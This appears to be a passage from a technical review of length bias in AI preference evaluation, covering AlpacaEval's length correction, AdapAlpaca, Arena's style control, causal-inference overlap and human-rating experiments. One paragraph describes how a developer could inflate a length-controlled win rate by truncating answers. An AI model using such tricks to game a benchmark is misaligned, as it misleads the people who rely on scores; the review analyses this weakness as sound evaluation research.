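The baseline's range shrank from 41 percentage points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. Claude 2.1's detailed answers still scored 12 points higher than its concise ones. Some of the remaining differences may reflect real differences in quality, because a concise answer can leave out useful content.

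With the length correction, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement has a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that the judge overvalued length compared with Arena's voters. The corrected scores may still have some length bias, because the voters may also have favoured longer answers.

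A developer could exploit the correction by cutting every answer to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the original win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. A weak penalty on large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. The attack works because it creates a relationship between the length gap and the quality gap. Prompts can bias a length coefficient in ordinary data in the same way.

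### Length-matched references

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) argues that correcting for length after the judge has seen the answers is unreliable. Its benchmark, AdapAlpaca, instead matches the baseline's answer to the length of the answer being judged. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares a 350-word answer with the reference of 200 to 400 words, and a 900-word answer with the reference of 800 to 1,000.

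AdapAlpaca doesn't estimate a length coefficient, so it doesn't matter if the effect of length varies between prompts. But it measures whether a model's answer is better than a reference of similar length, even if that length is inappropriate for the prompt. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks whether a tweet is offensive, and a model writes more than 500 words. People preferred the much shorter original reference, while GPT-4 preferred the long answer. With a reference of similar length, people and GPT-4 agreed, but the comparison no longer reflected people's preference for a short answer.

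Hu and colleagues also had 25 people with expertise in language models compare answers using both the original and the length-matched references. The table shows the win rates for six of their nine sets of answers.

| Answers | People, original reference | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, matched reference | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
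| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 25.7% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 31.0% | 8.6% | 7.4% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5% | 38.5% | 40.0% | 38.9% |

They compare the first two columns and conclude that the length-controlled win rate disagrees with people, but the columns measure different things. The people judged answers at their original lengths, while the length-controlled rate predicts the result if the lengths were equal. If people care about length, the two should differ.

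The votes with matched references are a fairer comparison. Across all nine sets, the length-controlled rate differs from the human rate by an average of 13.6 percentage points with the original references and 8.3 with the matched ones. Much, but not all, of the apparent error therefore comes from comparing different questions. The length-controlled rate is still about 18 points too high for Llama's concise answers and about 22 points too high for Qwen's. Imperfect matching may explain part of this, since the shortest references average 146 words, which is still much longer than a 40-word answer.

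AdapAlpaca's win rates were within 1.2 percentage points of the human rates in all nine sets. The averages agree closely, but people and the judge could still disagree about individual instructions.

The human voters favoured detailed answers about as much as the judge did, which also complicates the idea that the judge overvalues length. With the original references, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 51 percentage points higher with detailed answers than with concise ones when people voted, and 50 points higher when the judge did. Neither figure measures a pure preference for length, because the detailed answers also contained more information.

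### When a model's answers are always longer

To predict the result at equal length, the regression needs some answers that are about as long as the baseline's. Suppose a model's answers are 1,000 characters longer than the baseline's on average, with a standard deviation of 200. Even an answer two standard deviations below that average is 600 characters longer than the baseline's. The formula turns this gap into tanh(600/200), or 0.995, and an average gap into more than 0.999. The length term is therefore almost the same on every instruction, and the regression can't distinguish the effect of longer answers from the effect of a stronger model.

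Dubois and colleagues raise this lack of overlap as a problem for a simpler method, which averages a model's win rate on instructions where its answer is longer with its win rate where its answer is shorter. A model that nearly always writes more has too few shorter answers for a stable estimate. Their regression can still produce a number in that case, but that number depends heavily on the assumed shape of the length curve and the penalty on φ.

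Hu and colleagues' reference answers show what can happen. They scored each set against AlpacaEval's original baseline answers, which average 364 words.

| Average length of answers | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 words | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 words | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 words | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 words | 67.0% | 36.2% |

For the first four sets, the correction reduces the range of win rates from about 50 percentage points to about 10. Between 708 and 913 words, the original win rate falls by 4 points, while the length-controlled win rate falls by 18. A likely reason is that nearly all answers over 800 words are longer than the baseline's, so there is very little data for estimating the win rate at equal length.

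### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, faces the same problem with human votes. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a ranking with "style control" in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how it adds four style differences to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁ · (length difference) + γ₂ · (headings difference) + γ₃ · (bold difference) + γ₄ · (lists difference).

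The correction divides the length difference by the total length of the two answers. A difference of 20 tokens counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. The ranking uses only the model strengths, which estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. Length had the largest effect of the four style features. After the correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially and GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models.

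Arena's users write their own prompts, whereas AlpacaEval uses a fixed set. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a data set of Arena votes, notes that different pairs of models almost never get the same prompt. Each vote still compares two answers to one prompt, so the prompt offset cancels. Arena also samples models at random, which limits differences in the mix of prompts they get, though models available at different times may get a different mix.

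AlpacaEval's correction estimates a length coefficient for each model, while Arena's style coefficients are common to all models and prompts. Sharing coefficients reduces the overlap problem. If one model always writes more than its opponents, Arena can still estimate the effect of length from votes on other models. But this assumes that length and formatting have the same effect for every model and prompt. In the French arena, the results for code blocks were opposite on coding and writing prompts, which casts doubt on that assumption.

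Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the default for the search leaderboard while it studied the difference. This avoids applying an unsuitable correction, but leaves any effect of style in the scores. Coefficients fitted only to search votes would be an improvement, though Miroyan and colleagues found that the length coefficient varied even between kinds of search prompt.

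According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site still uses a Bradley–Terry model with added style features. Arena, formerly LMArena, has published the code. In May 2026, it began to count votes from direct chats that it had turned into comparisons. It corrects these votes for a bias towards the answer on the left and for an advantage to models from the same company as the model in the earlier conversation. The company correction depends on the context of the prompt, but neither correction lets the effect of length vary with the prompt. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9.2 million votes on 427 models in its text ranking, which should be enough to estimate separate style coefficients for the common kinds of prompt.

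More votes would not solve the problem of the quality gap. Li and colleagues warn that length may correlate with quality for reasons they haven't measured. For example, writing out the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. They propose randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

### A reference length for each level of task

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) sets different reference lengths for different kinds of task. Its two levels of open-ended task are 852 standardised scenarios, which state a clinical question and the information needed to answer it, and 365 real-world scenarios, which present a full laboratory report without stating the problem. An automated grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 against criteria written by physicians, and gives 0 to any answer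 with a safety-critical error. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria.

To measure the effect of length, the researchers had two models answer 406 of the scenarios three times, with instructions to be concise, to interpret the report as usual, or to give a detailed interpretation. Because each model answered the same scenarios at all three lengths, differences between the scenarios can't explain the result. On average, scores rose by 0.058 per 1,000 characters. They adjusted the answers of all ten models in the study with the formula

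adjusted score = score − 0.0000575 × (length in characters − reference length),

with a minimum of zero. The reference length is 1,151 characters for standardised scenarios and 1,730 for real-world ones. An answer of 1,440 characters therefore loses about 0.017 on a standardised scenario and gains about 0.017 on a real-world one. Answers with safety-critical errors stay at zero.

The separate reference lengths have little effect on the ranking. All ten models answer the same scenarios, so a change in the reference length raises or lowers their scores by nearly the same amount. With a reference length of 1,730 characters for both levels, no score on the standardised scenarios would have risen by more than about 0.033. The reference lengths mainly affect how a model's score on one level compares with its score on the other.

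Each reference length is the median length of the ten models' ordinary answers, not a judgment of how long an answer should be, so it would rise if the models all became wordier. Also, if two answers have the same original score, the shorter one always gets the higher adjusted score, even if it is far below the reference length.

The slope, which can change the ranking, is assumed to be the same at both levels. This may be a reasonable simplification, because the average slopes were similar, at 0.061 and 0.054 per 1,000 characters. The two models' slopes differed more on the standardised scenarios, at 0.079 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.042 for Qwen3.8-Max. Neither comparison shows how much the effect of length varies between scenarios within a level.

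The adjustment left the order of the models unchanged on real-world scenarios. On standardised ones, Kimi-K3 replaced Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in second place. Zhao and colleagues point out that the instructions changed the answers' content as well as their length, so the adjustment may also remove credit for useful content. They present it as a test of how sensitive the ranking is to length, not as a way to remove the influence of length.

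## What conditioning on the prompt cannot settle

Zhao and colleagues deliberately varied length in their clinical benchmark. Ordinary preference data seldom contain such deliberate variation, and statistical adjustment cannot add it afterwards.

### When a kind of prompt always gets long answers

Suppose every answer to an analysis prompt is about 400 words long. We can't learn from the labels on those prompts whether people would have preferred 150 words, because nobody saw an answer of that length. In causal inference, this problem is called a lack of overlap. A reward model will still score a 150-word answer, but the score will depend on what the model learned from lookups and other prompts that do get short answers.

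Overlap is usually a matter of degree. The more the length gap varies, the more precisely a developer can estimate the effect of length. If the standard deviation of the length gap is 100 words on lookups and 20 words on analysis prompts, the developer needs about 25 times as many comparisons on analysis prompts as on lookups to estimate the effect equally precisely.

Taken literally, overlap requires every possible prompt and pair of answers to have some chance of appearing in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace this with a weaker condition that covers only the features that affect the reward, such as task type, completeness and conciseness. Every combination of these features must have some chance of appearing. Even this condition often comes close to failing, because complete answers are rarely concise.

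They tested the consequences on UltraFeedback, a data set in which each answer has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to generate the preference labels. They then built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons, each with a different correlation between the two answers' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following. They trained the reward models on the texts and labels, without the scores.

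| Correlation in training | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy on data that reverse the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The last column covers only comparisons in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. These seem to be harder, since accuracy was 4.8 points lower on them even when the training correlation was zero, but the difference grew to 9.8 points at a correlation of 0.9. An answer that is better in both qualities wins however they are weighted, so a reward model can learn the weights only from comparisons where the two qualities conflict. If the differences are normally distributed, these make up 50% of comparisons at a correlation of 0, but only 14% at 0.9.

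The experiment concerns truthfulness and instruction-following, not length, and its labels came from a formula instead of raters. Still, it shows that a reward model can get worse at separating two correlated qualities while looking almost as accurate on familiar data. Length and completeness could cause the same problem. The correlation doesn't have to be extreme, since it is 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole.

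Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical difficulty that enough data would overcome, because some conflicting comparisons remain. Their other experiment includes a case where none remain. It uses comparisons judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness, with different kinds of prompt for each aim. An ordinary reward model received the rater's aim as an extra input. Another was trained to remove information about the aim from its internal representation of the text. When 90% of the training prompts matched the rater's aim, this training raised accuracy on mismatched prompts from 55.9% to 58.9%. When all of them matched, it didn't help (53.5%, compared with 54.9% for the ordinary model).

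Developers can often create the missing overlap by having a model write 150-word answers to analysis prompts. They would need to check that the short answers keep the important content, because otherwise the answers would differ in quality as well as length. It takes less work to apply a length correction only within the range of lengths that raters saw, but reinforcement learning may push the policy outside that range.

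### How finely to describe a prompt

Within a broad group such as "coding", users still differ widely in how much detail they request. Treating every prompt as its own group avoids this, but most groups would then contain only one comparison. With 10,000 comparisons split equally into ten groups, the standard error of the longer answer's win rate is about 1.6 percentage points in each group. With 1,000 groups, it is about 16 points, which is too large to tell whether people in a group prefer longer or shorter answers.

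*Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of methods that use text to remove confounding, lists several ways to represent a text, including word counts, topic models and embeddings. It calls the design of good representations an open research question. An embedding is a list of numbers, computed so that similar texts get similar lists. Embeddings are a compromise between broad labels and exact prompts, because when a prompt has only one comparison, an analyst can also use comparisons from similar prompts.

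Adding the embedding to a Bradley–Terry model as a separate term would do nothing, since anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels. The embedding has to multiply something that differs between the two answers:

log-odds that A beats B = (b₀ + w · e(x)) × (length gap) + (other differences between the answers).

Here e(x) is the prompt's embedding, and b₀ and the weights w come from fitting the model to the labels. The first bracket is the estimated effect of length for that prompt. The formula lets this effect vary between prompts, but quality still confounds the length gap unless the other differences include a good measure of content.

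Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, works out what adjustment through an embedding assumes. The analysis treats each text as a mixture of topics, so a question about baking soda might be 70% cooking and 30% chemistry. Under this model, controlling for the embedding is equivalent to controlling for the mixture, which is enough only under certain conditions:

- The mixture captures all the confounding.
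- There is overlap at every mixture.
- The embedding has enough dimensions, at least one fewer than the number of topics.
- Different mixtures have different embeddings. Freyaldenhoven proves this for one kind of embedding but has to assume it for pretrained ones.

Prompts may not meet these conditions. "Explain photosynthesis in one sentence" and "Explain photosynthesis in full detail" have almost the same topics but call for very different lengths. An embedding that mainly reflects topic would give both prompts nearly the same length coefficient. Embeddings from current language models may separate them better, but a developer would have to test this. Short prompts also cause a problem, because Freyaldenhoven's result is exact only for a text's expected embedding. The error from using the actual words is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of words, so it is about ten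 times as large for a 10-word prompt as for a 1,000-word document.

A more detailed representation of the prompt can also reduce overlap. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) considers the effect of an attribute of a text, such as the effect of an email's politeness on how quickly it gets a reply. Adjusting for the whole email leaves no overlap, because the text determines whether the email is polite. Similarly, a detailed representation of a prompt may come close to determining an answer's length. If the representation includes a request for exactly 50 words, for example, nearly all the answers to prompts with that representation will have about 50 words.

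They discard whatever predicts only the attribute. They train a language model to predict how long each email would take to get a reply if it were polite and if it were rude, then adjust for these two predictions instead of the text. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (Veitch, Sridhar and Blei, 2019) similarly builds embeddings around the aspects of a text that predict both the attribute under study and the outcome. Applied to prompts, this approach would keep the level of detail requested, which affects both length and ratings. It would drop a turn of phrase that makes a model write more but is otherwise unrelated to the rating.

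Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that existing methods of this kind don't directly apply to preference pairs. A developer can still check how much the choice of representation matters by comparing results from broad labels, finer labels and embeddings. If the estimated effect on win rates keeps changing as the description gets finer, the coarser descriptions were probably missing something important.

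### What the prompt leaves out

Both of these methods assume that the prompt's text contains every common cause that matters, but a prompt may leave out things that affect what its sender wants. A first-time buyer and a bank employee could send the same question about mortgages, even though the buyer wants every step explained and the employee wants a single figure.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied such differences in PRISM, a public data set from late 2023. PRISM's 1,396 participants first rated how important seven attributes of AI responses, such as factuality and safety, were to them. Length was not among them. Participants then held a median of six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four language models answered the participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every response from 1 to 100. Participants also wrote comments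 after the conversation.

Chen and colleagues compared ratings within each conversation, which holds the prompt and the person fixed. They also adjusted for the model, the response's position on the screen and other features of the text. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, the largest figure for any of the 12 features they measured.

They then searched the comments for requests about length. For each participant, they calculated the share of conversations with a request for shorter answers minus the share with a request for longer ones. When this balance was one standard deviation higher in a person's other conversations, the 5.56-point effect of length fell by 0.78 points. It fell by 0.68 when they counted only earlier conversations. Requests in the same conversation had no detectable link with the effect of length (a fall of 0.10,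 p = 0.54).

Participants made these requests in comments they wrote after rating the responses, not in the prompt, so the results don't show that people disregard their own instructions. Someone could give the longest response the highest rating and then complain that it was too long. The search also missed about four fifths of the requests, and about a quarter of the comments it flagged were false positives. It found requests for longer answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%, so the association may come mainly from people who wanted longer answers.

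The effect of length on ratings can vary between people as well as between prompts. Chen and colleagues let the effect vary between people and between one person's conversations. The average effect was 0.23, and both standard deviations were 0.17, so the two sources contributed equally to the variation. If both follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people would on average prefer shorter responses, and length would lower ratings in about 17% of conversations.

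Only the person who wrote a PRISM prompt rated the responses to it, so the variation between conversations also includes changes in that person's mood or attention. Some of the variation comes from identifiable features of the request. The effect of response length was 1.38 points larger for each standard deviation of prompt length, and 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. Accounting for these features hardly changed the variation between people, so that variation isn't just due to some people writing longer prompts. However, the evidence for variation between people depends on the statistical model, because a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm it.

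If people differ this much, a reward model could take the user into account as well as the prompt. This helped little in PRISM. A general model correctly predicted which of two responses a person would rate higher 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's requests from other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model with no personal information raised it by 1.11.

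The likely reason is that six conversations are too few. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's length effect from two random halves of their conversations, the correlation between the estimates was 0.02. In their simulations, it was about 0.04 even when people differed as much as the model implies. Until developers have longer histories, letting users choose the response length may work better than inferring it.

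### When the preference itself is a mistake

With good overlap, a suitable description of every prompt and a long history for every user, a developer could accurately estimate how length affects ratings. But the estimates wouldn't show whether the raters were right to favour longer answers. For example, people may favour length most on medical questions because they can't check the answers and take length as a sign of expertise. A method such as adaptive length bias mitigation would then learn to reward length most on these questions.

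There is experimental evidence that people can be misled in this way. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer to a question was correct. Different participants saw the same question with a long explanation, a short one or only a statement of how sure the model was. In one of the three versions of the experiment, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34.

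Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at recognising which were correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random, the chance that a participant had more confidence in the correct one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the statement of certainty. Guessing would give 50%. The experiment measured confidence, not preference, but people are presumably more likely to choose an answer they trust.

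Additional text can also be useful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation to a correct answer raised participants' own accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2%, but adding one to an incorrect answer lowered it. Whether a preference for explained answers benefits people therefore depends partly on whether the answer is correct, and a developer can't learn that from the prompt alone.

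Comparing reward models with human raters doesn't solve this problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting or jargon, and measured how often reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges. Training the reward models on examples in which the exaggerated answer loses reduced disagreement about length by 3.4 percentage points. But it increased disagreement about lists from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original models already favoured lists about as often as people did. This test takes the human majority as the standard, so it can detect a bias that training added but not one that the raters share.

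### Experiments that would help

Many of these problems arise because nobody controlled the length of the answers. An experimenter could write each answer at, say, 100, 200 and 400 words, with the same claims, steps and warnings, and randomly assign pairs of versions to raters. Every prompt would then have answers of every length, and longer answers wouldn't tend to have better content. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting pairs that differ in only one feature, prioritizing those where the reward model's predictions are least certain.

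Changing only the length of an answer is difficult, because a language model that rewrites it may also correct errors or add its own style. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduce this problem by having the model lengthen an answer and then shorten the long version. They compare the long version with the new short one, so the model has rewritten both.

Conditioning on the prompt still doesn't guarantee that the responses have equal content. In one illustration, the short answer is a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise. The long one adds jogging, cycling, a daily target of 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol. A rater who preferred the long answer might be responding to the added facts rather than to its length.

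The experiment would also need to be large. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 pairs for each feature, a reasonable number for estimating an overall average but not for comparing kinds of prompt. Suppose the longer version wins 55% of the time on one kind of prompt and 65% on another. An experimenter would need about 370 independent comparisons for each kind of prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

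Raters could also compare the same long and short answers twice, once as replies to a request for detail and once as replies to a request for brevity. If the quality gap is the same for both requests, subtracting one set of log-odds from the other removes it:

(log-odds that the long answer wins, given the detailed request) − (log-odds that it wins, given the brief request) = [b(detailed) − b(brief)] × (length gap).

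Suppose the long answer has 300 more words and wins 80% of comparisons after the detailed request but 40% after the brief one. The log-odds of winning differ by 1.79, so the effect of length differs by about 0.6 per 100 words. This design works even if one answer has better content, but it measures only how much the effect of length changes between requests, not the effect for either request. It also fails if the extra content is worth more to someone who asked for detail, because the quality gap then changes too.

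To separate differences between raters from differences between prompts, a study would need many prompts per rater and several raters per prompt. Assigning the prompts at random would also stop raters' tastes from influencing which prompts they get. But raters would then be judging answers to questions they hadn't asked, so they might not know how much detail the original user needed.

None of these designs shows whether a preference for length is justified. To find out, an experimenter could also measure how well people do with each version. For example, one group could choose between a long and a short guide to filling in a tax form, while two other groups each use one of the guides. A preference for the long guide is probably justified if its users make fewer errors, but looks more like a mistake if they make just as many and take longer.

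Asking raters to explain their choices, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest, is less reliable for this purpose. In PRISM, the reasons people gave were closely related to how well they thought the response performed, but only weakly to its measured length. People also rated longer responses as more factual and informative. A rater could therefore be influenced by length yet sincerely report choosing the more informative answer.

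Measuring errors would suit a tax guide but not a short story or a reply to a grieving person. For the story and the reply, the developer would first have to decide what counts as a good result, and people could reasonably disagree about whether enjoyment or reassurance justifies the extra length.
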